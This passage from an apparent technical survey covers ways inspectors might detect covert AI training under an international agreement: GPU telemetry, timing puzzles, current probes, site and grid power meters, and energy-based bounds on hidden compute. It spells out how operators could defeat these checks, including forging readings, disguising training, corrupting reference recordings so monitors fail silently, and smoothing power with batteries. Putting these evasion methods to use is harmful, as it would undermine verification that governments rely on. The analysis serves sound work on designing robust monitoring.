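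The main objection to all these detectors is that an operator who controls the machine can forge or replay the readings instead of disguising the training. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs have no reliable safeguard against this. Even the H100 has no built-in log that its owner can't alter.

Disguise costs the evader something, because the chip has to spend time on other work or run below its capacity. Forgery leaves the training at full speed. None of the detection rates above apply to it. For an operator hiding its own training, Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware would need three protections:

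- A tamper-resistant path for the readings, so that the monitoring software gets them from a protected part of the chip and the operator can't change them on the way.
- A signed channel to the inspector, using a key stored in the hardware. Each message would also have to include a fresh number so that the operator couldn't send an old recording.
- A secure start-up process for the monitoring software, so that the operator couldn't swap in a detector that labels everything as inference.

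An inspector would need all three. Signing the readings, for instance, is pointless if the operator can change them before the chip signs them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining problem is mainly hardware security, and that problem looks harder than the one they worked on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors, and that Nvidia does not intend its own protected mode to resist advanced physical attacks.

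### Timing tests on an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues tried to remove the need for trusted readings. In their approach, the inspector sends the GPU a puzzle, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the chip is busy with another job, the answer should arrive late. The operator can lie about power draw, but it can't easily return a correct answer before some machine has done the calculation.

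They tested four kinds of puzzle, each of which occupies a different part of the chip:

- A search puzzle asks for a number that gives a rare result when put through a scrambling function. The only way to find one is to try many numbers, which the GPU can do in parallel.
- A delay puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, so extra chips can't speed up any one chain.
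- A matrix puzzle uses tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models.
- A memory test fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks, at an unpredictable moment, for an answer that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, fetching it takes longer.

The search puzzle is a noisy measure of a chip's speed because solving it depends on luck. If each try succeeds with probability p, a puzzle takes 1/p tries on average, but the time for a single puzzle varies by about as much as the average. Averaging over n puzzles reduces that error by a factor of √n, so an inspector would need about 100 puzzles to estimate the chip's speed to within 10%. The delay puzzle has much steadier timing.

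The puzzles took longer when the chip was doing other work. On a T4, an older Nvidia GPU, a language model with 7 billion weights delayed the search puzzle more than one with 1.1 billion did. The matrix puzzle showed a similar effect on an H100. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-weight model was too large to fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data, so the delay revealed its presence.

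These results show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, which isn't enough to identify training. Although Rahman and Tajdari say the study is about detecting training, the competing jobs were all inference. Training and inference both use the tensor cores and fill the memory, so an inspector can learn very little from a late answer at a site that has declared inference. The tests would be more useful for checking a claim that certain chips are idle. Even then, an inspector would need to know how often the tests are wrong, and Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no error rates.

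The tests also burden honest operators. The three calculation puzzles run continuously, which raises power use and slows legitimate inference. The memory test barely affects speed or power, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory, which a company serving a large model would need. The tests also can't show whether an answer came from the chip under test or from another chip of the same model. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation, but an operator with spare chips could exploit it. Testing every chip at the same moment might prevent that, but it would interrupt the whole site.

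An independent power reading could be a simpler way to check what the chip reports. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer, using a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary jobs, each extra watt that the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the plug, so an operator that forged the chip's power reading would also have to explain why the wall power didn't match. The plug also picked up some activity that the GPU readings missed. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work so hard that the rest of the machine drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

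## Can power meters outside the operator's control reveal training?

A power meter that inspectors own and install can reliably reveal training on a single GPU, and simulations suggest that one could do so for a whole data centre. The operator can't forge the meter's readings in software, though it could forge on-chip telemetry that way. To hide training from the meter, it has to change how the machines draw power, which usually makes training slower or less efficient.

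Power meters closer to the chips record more detail but are harder to install and guard. A probe on one GPU's supply cable picks up changes lasting a tiny fraction of a second, but inspectors need access inside the operator's servers, and a large site might need thousands of probes. A meter where power enters the building is easier to install and guard, but it measures the combined power of every chip, fan and pump, and would probably take only about ten readings a second. A utility's billing meter, further out still, usually stores one reading every 15 minutes.

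### A probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work. Training accounted for 510 of these and inference for 170, using 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip.

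Their detector has the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's, each a random forest. The forests use 30 numbers that mostly describe how much of the signal is fast fluctuation and how much is slow. None depends on how much current the chip draws overall. On language models it had not learned from, the detector correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct for 55% of them.

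The very high sampling rate made little difference. Almost all of the signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original rate, so a cheaper instrument would probably work.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. For each disguise, the table gives the detection rates of a detector trained on no disguises and of one trained on the other three. The ranges show statistical uncertainty across the 17 models.

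| Disguise | Learned from no disguises | Learned from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA was also the weak point of the telemetry detector. Here the weight update takes up only about 1% of a recording, so it barely affects numbers calculated over the full five seconds. The extra rule looks for the dip in current that the update causes, and measures its depth:

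depth of dip = 1 − (lowest average current over 20 milliseconds) / (median current over the recording)

Steady computing gives a depth near 0, while the disguised LoRA recordings typically reached about 0.68. An idle chip can produce a deep dip too, so the rule also requires slow fluctuations to make up more than half of the signal during the dip. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had held back from the calibration.

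The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models with reported slowdowns, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That delay would be a nuisance for a government but probably wouldn't deter it on its own.

The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, not token generation. This makes the test harder in one way, because prompt processing is the phase of inference most like training. But a commercial service also spends much of its time generating tokens, and this experiment can't show how often the detector would mistake that work for training.

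### Flagging anything the operator did not declare

A detector that learns from examples may fail on work unlike those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found this after training two detectors on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applying them to new recordings from an H200. The detector that had learned from disguises flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one hidden training run entirely. Kimpson's detectors were not exact copies of the originals, and reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%.

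Kimpson's alternative is one-class detection. The detector learns only from the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. Inspectors therefore don't have to anticipate each way an operator might disguise training.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of electrical current readings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was token generation, prompt processing and idling. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, described each with 25 numbers, and used an isolation forest to score how unusual each window was. This method repeatedly splits the data at random until each window is separated from the others. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they score higher.

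Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a second set of recordings of declared work. The monitor starts a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five kinds of disguised training, none of which it had learned from. On a separate test day, Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the bursts began, and Kimpson counted those as detected only where the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between bursts.

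One alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but we can infer little from this about a busy chip, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for only 28 minutes. No alarm occurred in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The test day included no prompt processing.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the chip ran non-AI work that Kimpson had not declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An operator would therefore have to declare every kind of work it does, which might be difficult for a company that serves many models to unpredictable customers. The signals also changed from day to day. In a smaller check, a detector that had learned from about four minutes of token generation on one day flagged 29% of token generation on other days. Inspectors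 would therefore need to record over several days.

### How a bad reference recording hides training

One-class detection depends on reference recordings from the operator's own chips, and the operator may try to corrupt them. Kimpson's detector uses some of these recordings to learn what declared work looks like and the rest to set the threshold.

Inspectors would quickly notice some mistakes. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

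Suppose instead that the operator secretly trains for a short time while inspectors make the threshold recording. The training windows score high because they don't resemble the declared work. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so once about 5% of the recording is training, the threshold rises into the range of training scores and hidden training no longer stands out. Declared work falls even further below the threshold than before, so inspectors see no extra false alarms that would alert them to the failure.

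A small amount of training in the reference data was enough to make the monitor fail silently. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of declared work (about 28 minutes), the monitor missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work in every window. Training in the other part of the reference also caused a silent failure, because the detector learned to treat training as normal. About four minutes of training, or 7% of that part, was enough to hide full fine-tuning completely.

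An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson included idle time in the recording used to set the threshold, but not in the recordings the detector learned from, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work.

Inspectors can test for silent failure by running a job they know is training. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of secret training, because the monitor in that case still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the hidden run that looked more like inference. A useful test job therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden job would.

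Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. This is almost circular, since inspectors need some other way to rule out training before they can build a detector for it. But they would need that assurance only while recording, and the detector could then run for much longer.

### Tracking the rhythm from a site meter

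Kimpson and colleagues doubt that real agreements would often give inspectors access to individual boards, so they designed a detector for a meter on the incoming power supply of a rack or a whole site. The fine detail of a weight update isn't visible there, but the rhythm of training iterations should be, because the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

All the power traces in this study are simulated. The training traces follow a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which is based on published measurements. Ko and Zhu could not test the model quantitatively against real sites because companies keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured traces.

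The simulation compares a site where one main training run uses 90% of the AI power with a site where inference takes that run's place. Both sites also run eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The main run completes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second. This rate drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run for tens of seconds to hours. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses such a signal.

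The solution comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that changes pitch. The detector works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz).
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is 0 for a typical frequency and 3 for one about 20 times stronger.
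4. It picks one frequency in each frame so as to get the highest total contrast, minus one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency between frames.
5. It divides that total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is the score that only 1% of simulated traces without the main run exceed.

The score is therefore:

score = (total contrast along the best path − number of frequency steps) / 36

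Suppose a rhythm has a contrast of 3 at 0.94 Hz in one frame. In the next frame it moves up one frequency to 1.00 Hz, where its contrast is again 3, and the contrast at 0.94 Hz falls to 0.5. Following the rhythm earns 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 points, after subtracting 1 for the move, while staying at 0.94 Hz earns only 3.5. Ordinary inference in the model produces strong fluctuations at scattered frequencies, so a path either loses points for many jumps or gains few because the contrast is low. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly because the best path to any frequency must extend the best path to some frequency in the previous frame.

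With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught all undisguised runs when drift was moderate and 96% with the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs when there was no drift but only 23% when drift was moderate.

The meter can be fairly simple. It needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. Meters that filter out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

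That range may be too narrow for real training, since some of the Microsoft jobs that Choukse and colleagues measured had much slower rhythms. Inspectors could search for slower rhythms too, but they would need longer frames, and the rhythm would have more time to drift within each frame.

The simulated site also runs either a large training job or inference in its main slot, never both. Kimpson and colleagues tested runs that used as little as 20% of the AI power and detected all of them, but other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest of that power. The study therefore doesn't show that a site meter would detect a banned run on 1% of a very large site's chips.

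### What it costs to hide from a site meter

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training at a total of 46 settings, and their detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Adding idle time between steps hid at most 24% of windows and made training take 159% longer per token. The only much more effective method was varying the amount of work in each step. One form hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%, with no drop in tokens processed per second.

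This disguise has a different cost, which is that the model learns less from the same data. In a standard model of training, the progress made by one step depends on its batch size, B:

progress = B / (B + N)

Here N is the noise scale, the batch size at which a step makes half the maximum possible progress. In a small experiment, Kimpson and colleagues measured N at about 14 micro-batches (small groups of training examples). By this formula, a step on 8 micro-batches makes 36% of the maximum progress and a step on 64 makes 82%. Eight times the data gives only 2.3 times the progress, so very uneven batches waste data.

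The researchers measured the extra compute these disguises need by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The disguise that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute than undisguised training to reach the same result. The one that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% after they tuned the training settings. Since the second disguise hid more and needed less compute, its figures are the ones that matter, and at those rates a month-long run would take nearly two months.

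A large run may not incur the same penalty. Under the formula, a developer would face a smaller penalty if the noise scale were large compared with the batches. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how large the penalty would be at the scale of leading models.

A disguise that hides training in most five-minute windows can still fail over a day. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 windows without the main run that score at least as high. They convert p to 1/(2√p) and keep a running product of the results through the day, raising an alarm when it passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would trigger an alarm, but at an honest site, ordinary windows soon offset an occasional high score.

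In 2,000 simulated days without the main run, this test gave three false alarms. With the 55% disguise, it caught every run within six hours. With the 73% disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

This test would probably never have caught most of the runs that escaped, because their scores were too close to an honest site's. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its rhythm, which the simulation chose at random. An operator that knew the detector well might choose a rhythm that is harder to detect, so its chance of escaping could be higher than 13%. Inspectors also have less time to catch a run at a large site. Even if it used 93% more compute, a 10^24 FLOP run would take only about 13 hours on 100,000 chips.

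### Regular loads that are not training

The site-meter detector finds a regular rhythm, but training isn't the only source of one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads and included two kinds of real training for comparison. They tested these with three detectors that each use more information from the power trace than the tracking score alone. All three had separated training perfectly from the researchers' ordinary inference model.

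| Simulated load | Is it training a model? | Share of traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps whose weight updates are thrown away | No | 100% |
| Gradient calculations without weight updates | No | 97–100% |
| A non-AI program with a training-like cycle | No | 100% |
| A hardware power controller that cycles up and down | No | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive at regular intervals | No | 100% |
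| Training that makes up half of the metered load | Yes | 100% |
| Training with a drifting, irregular rhythm | Yes | 47–100% |

These results don't show how often real inference or scientific computing would cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues made the first three loads from their own training model, with small changes or none, so it isn't surprising that the detectors flagged them. The test illustrates that no power meter can distinguish two jobs that produce the same power trace. A faster meter wouldn't help with the first load in the table, because the chip carries out the update before discarding it.

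Measurements partly support the power-controller example. Kimpson and colleagues found that a real A100's own power management produced a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. They expect this cycle to be relatively weaker at a large site because the controllers on separate cards don't cycle together.

They suggest that inspectors keep a list of the known rhythms at each site and discount alarms that match. Gravitational-wave researchers do the same with interference from their instruments. But an operator, unlike the source of a gravitational wave, can learn what is on the list and change the rhythm of its training to match.

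The draft treaty allows small training runs, which also have a rhythm, and the rhythm doesn't reveal how large a run is. A run's size depends on its total amount of computing, which the same three researchers tried to estimate from power draw in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

### Batteries and power smoothing

Equipment between the chips and the meter can remove the rhythm altogether. For example, a battery could discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, so the site meter would record a flat load. This wouldn't slow training, but the operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and some lost energy. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to do this, but they did simulate weaker smoothing. Removing half of the rhythm made almost no difference to detection, while removing 90–100% of it near the middle of the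 search range cut detection to 45–63%.

Honest operators increasingly have reasons to install such equipment. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swing of 100,000 H100s training together at 66.7 megawatts. It also describes an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation about large computing loads. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that limit how much a site's demand may oscillate. According to *EasyRider*, some proposed data centres have failed to get approval because of the instability that training could cause.

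The *EasyRider* prototype uses filters and batteries in each rack to spread a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. This would largely remove a rhythm of about one cycle per second from the power draw. Ardestani and colleagues describe smoothing software at Meta that needs no new equipment and that engineers can turn on with a single setting.

If a battery smooths the site's power draw, inspectors could put a meter between the battery and the chips. They could also meter the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both are practical when one large battery serves the whole site or a row of racks. If the batteries are inside the racks, inspectors need meters there too, which loses much of the convenience of a site meter. An agreement that relies on site meters would probably have to require operators to declare their smoothing equipment and let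 inspectors measure on both sides of it.

### Measurements from the grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied power monitoring from the grid, mainly as a way to find undeclared sites. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Parshall concludes that such a cluster would be easy to spot on its own meter, but could go unnoticed if it shared a meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power.

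Parshall also tested the training rhythm against real background loads, which the site-meter study lacked. These tests are more relevant to declared sites. Parshall took power logs from three training jobs on H100s, scaled them to 16 chips where necessary, and added them to recordings from power lines at two Californian research campuses. Parshall notes that AI wrote the appendices containing these tests.

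The results depended heavily on the wiring. Most commercial supplies have three separate phases. When all 16 chips were on one phase, the detector found two of the jobs in 100% of hours on a building supply of about 250 kilovolt-amperes (a little over 200 kilowatts). When the chips were spread evenly over all three phases, the detection rate for a fine-tuning job was clearly above the false-alarm rate in only one test, where it was 32% of hours. A job with a power swing about three times as large was easier to find in the same building, but the detector couldn't find it on a campus supply more than 20 times larger. The tests used small clusters among unrelated equipment, so they don't rule out detecting a run that uses most of a data centre's power.

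Two findings raise some doubts about the site-meter simulations. All three jobs repeated their steps every 10 to 16 seconds (about 0.06–0.1 Hz), well below the 0.3–1.7 Hz range that Kimpson and colleagues search. One campus also had ordinary equipment that cycled at 1.00 and 1.17 Hz, inside that range. Such equipment might be too small to matter at a large data centre, but inspectors would have to check.

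Real background loads also changed from week to week, which made false alarms hard to control. On one campus, a standard statistical test that assumes a steady background should have produced false alarms in about 0.12 of 120 hours, but it produced them in 37 to 110 hours, depending on the settings. Thresholds based on each site's own earlier readings worked much better, although a few tests still gave 7 to 13 times as many false alarms as intended. Kimpson and colleagues' 1% false-alarm rate comes from a simulated background whose statistics stay the same, so the rate at a real site could easily be higher.

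Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more sceptical about using the grid to find hidden AI sites. They point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and that a load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with ordinary businesses. An operator could also generate its own electricity, and inspectors would need the utility's cooperation.

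Parshall's data partly answer the first objection, because very steady loads were uncommon. Only 6 of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts ran almost as steadily as an AI cluster. But Parshall assumes that a country is monitoring its own grid with trustworthy data, while Koopmanschap and Barten also consider states that refuse to cooperate. This difference explains much of their disagreement.

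These objections are weaker at a declared site, because inspectors know the address and can meter any generators. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves include power measurements among the checks for monitored sites.

Grid-style accounting could also help show that a declared site has no unmonitored machines. Inspectors would subtract the power used by metered equipment from the power entering the site and investigate the remainder. Parshall tried this on part of one campus network carrying about a megawatt. Switching on a 26-kilowatt cluster would have raised the remainder by five to seven times its typical variation, but by only slightly more than its largest jumps on an ordinary day. A cluster already running when monitoring began would have looked like part of the normal losses until it stopped or restarted.

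## How much hidden work can a power reading rule out?

The detectors described so far are meant to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Inspectors could instead ask how much work it did, by applying Scher and Thiergart's bookkeeping to electricity rather than chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing that the electricity could have powered, inspectors no longer need to know what the leftover work was.

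*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers estimating operations from power draw but warns that the conversion is "not straightforward". Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also designed the site-meter detector, calculate how far off such an estimate could be in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They generously assume that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the declared job really ran, which inspectors would have to check by other means. Even so, they find that a power reading rules out very little unless inspectors know a good deal more about the work.

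### One power reading fits many amounts of work

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip would draw without calculating anything. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. If each operation takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the other 200 watts support 100 trillion operations per second. If each takes 1 picojoule, they support 200 trillion, and the meter still reads 300 watts.

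The operator has a lot of control over the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use, and the cost ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. Four factors matter:

- **Number format.** Arithmetic on longer numbers switches more transistors. Going from the cheapest format (8-bit) to the most expensive (32-bit) multiplied the cost by 13.5.
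- **Data values.** Transistors use energy mainly when they switch, so multiplying zeros is cheap and multiplying numbers whose bits keep flipping is expensive. This made a difference of 1.88 times.
- **Voltage.** The energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed. The computing centre didn't let the researchers set the clock, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 from typical voltages.
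- **Memory use.** Fetching data from the main memory instead of the chip's cache added only 4%, because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Memory-bound work would probably show a bigger difference.

Other measurements support the claim that a chip's power draw depends on the data values it processes. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when they changed only the values in the matrices. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) use published A100 figures of 0.70 picojoules for an ordinary 16-bit matrix operation and 0.37 picojoules for one on padding zeros, a ratio of 1.9.

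Measuring for longer wouldn't solve this problem. It would average out random meter errors, but the bound already assumes there are none. The uncertainty is in the energy per operation, so the amount of work that could be hidden grows in proportion to the length of the measurement.

### Deriving the limit

Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computing that the power reading can't exclude, as a share of what the machine could have done in the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could have hidden up to a tenth of a machine's work. The derivation uses these symbols:

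- C is the machine's capacity: the number of operations it could do in the period at its peak speed in the declared format.
- h is the share of that capacity used by declared work.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation.
- r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation.
- D is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy for the period.
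- γ (gamma) is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

The declared work consists of h × C operations. Inspectors have to accept any energy reading that an honest operator could have produced, so they must allow for r_high joules per declared operation and the highest plausible overhead. A cheating operator does the declared work for r_low per operation and keeps the overhead as low as possible. It can then spend the difference on hidden work:

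spare energy = (r_high − r_low) × h × C + D

Dividing by r_hidden gives the number of hidden operations this energy can buy, and dividing again by C expresses it as a share of capacity:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + D / (r_hidden × C)

The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

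β is the smaller of the two limits. Suppose the machine could do 12 operations in the declared format, and the declared job takes 6 of them, so h is 0.5. If the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast, γ is 2, and the spare half of the period has room for 12 hidden operations. The capacity limit is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, or one full machine's worth of declared-format operations. This is why β can exceed 1.

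More declared work raises the energy limit, because it gives the operator more energy to save, but lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less time for hidden work, and none if the machine is fully occupied. The operator chooses h, so inspectors have to plan for the value at which the two limits are equal and β is highest.

### What the A100 measurements give

For the main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume that inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. That narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

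To price the hidden work, they added different amounts of it to an otherwise identical ten-second period and measured the extra energy. Each 8-bit operation added as little as 0.51 picojoules. Idle power, which depended on what the chip had just been doing, varied by 41.2 watts after allowing for meter error. At the chip's peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, these figures give:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

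capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The two are equal when h is about 0.42, where β is 1.16. If declared work used about 42% of the machine, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

This is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. It assumes the operator can achieve the lowest energy use for both declared and hidden work, and the lowest overhead, all at once. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. At the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, β would be 0.91.

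They therefore also built a schedule that works in practice. An honest run did a fixed amount of declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average. The largest hidden load that passed used 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the declared work used 0.216, so the machine did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work.

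The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. But the hidden operations in that schedule used only about 0.54 picojoules each, while the model computations the researchers measured separately used at least 2.5. The same energy would have been enough for only about a fifth as many of those. The experiment shows that operation counts based on power readings can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that an operator could hide useful training on the same scale.

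### What else inspectors would need to know

Additional information can reduce β a great deal. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added information or assumption | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Inspectors rerun the declared work to measure its energy, and know the original clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much per operation as the model computations tested | 0.071 |
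| The chip was never cold and idle during the period | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because it lets inspectors estimate how much energy the declared work should have used with its actual data. Some error remains because the inspectors' chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, based on three further A100s whose measurements agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from another manufacturer, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

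Learning the clock speed is the hardest part of this step. If inspectors don't know it, they don't know the voltage either, and β stays at about 1 even with re-execution. The chip could sign a record of its clock speed, the site could lock the clock, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the speed, but none of these methods is ready to use.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the hidden work's energy per operation, which inspectors can't check with the meter. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran one layer of a language model on real text and measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. That layer ran in 8-bit inference, not training, and they don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy. The assumption behind the last row is safer, because a chip that is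 busy throughout can't have the overhead of a cold one. Measuring the overhead directly would lower β further, to 0.030.

Inspectors could instead assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers. That assumption would lower β from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with it. Kimpson and colleagues argue that training a leading model in 8-bit whole numbers isn't practical. Their argument seems reasonable for an A100, but less so for newer chips, which can train with 8-bit numbers that have fractional parts.

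Even with a bound of 0.059, a large site could hide a banned run. If that figure applied to H100s, 1,000 of them would need about 200 days to do 10^24 hidden operations, but 100,000 would need only two. A run of 10^26 would take the larger site about 200 days. The figure might well be higher at a real site, because a meter there also measures cooling and power-conversion losses, and the operator can choose how to divide declared work among chips. Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s, read energy from the chips' own counters, and give no bound for a whole site.

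The bound also uses only the total energy, not when the chip used it. Real chips can't change power or clock speed arbitrarily fast, so power readings over time could rule out some schedules for hidden work.

### Does training give itself away by using three times the energy?

Training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue that an evader can move this energy around but can't get rid of it while still updating the weights.

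The argument only works if inspectors have an independent count of the tokens, because an operator that supplies its own count can make training look like serving by tripling the number. For example, training a model with 10 billion weights on one million tokens takes about 6×10^16 FLOP, the same as serving three million tokens, so the energy reading would fit a false claim to have served three million.

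A trustworthy count still wouldn't be enough, because the factor of three applies to arithmetic, and energy use doesn't closely track the amount of arithmetic. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) report training and inference energy for the model OLMo 2 7B in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. Training took 157 megawatt-hours for 4 trillion tokens, or about 0.14 joules per token. They also ran 2,400 chat requests of roughly 450 tokens each, counting prompts and answers.

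| Use of the model | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.14 joules |
| Inference, all requests at once | 0.06 joules |
| Inference, 8 requests per second | 0.16 joules |
| Inference, 1 request per second | 1.2 joules |

Inference used less energy per token than training only when the chip had all the requests at once. At one request per second, inference used more than eight times as much energy per token as training, probably mainly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each step of token generation, however few users share that step. Karfakis and colleagues use figures for an A100 in which moving one byte from memory takes as much energy as about 150 matrix operations at 16-bit precision. A chip also uses power while it waits for requests, without producing any tokens.

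Energy per token also depends on the length of the answer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran a small model on an H200 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules for 10-token answers to 0.72 joules for 512-token answers, because the energy used to read the prompt was spread over more output. When prompt tokens were counted too, energy per token rose more than fourfold with the longer answers, from about 0.018 joules to 0.08.

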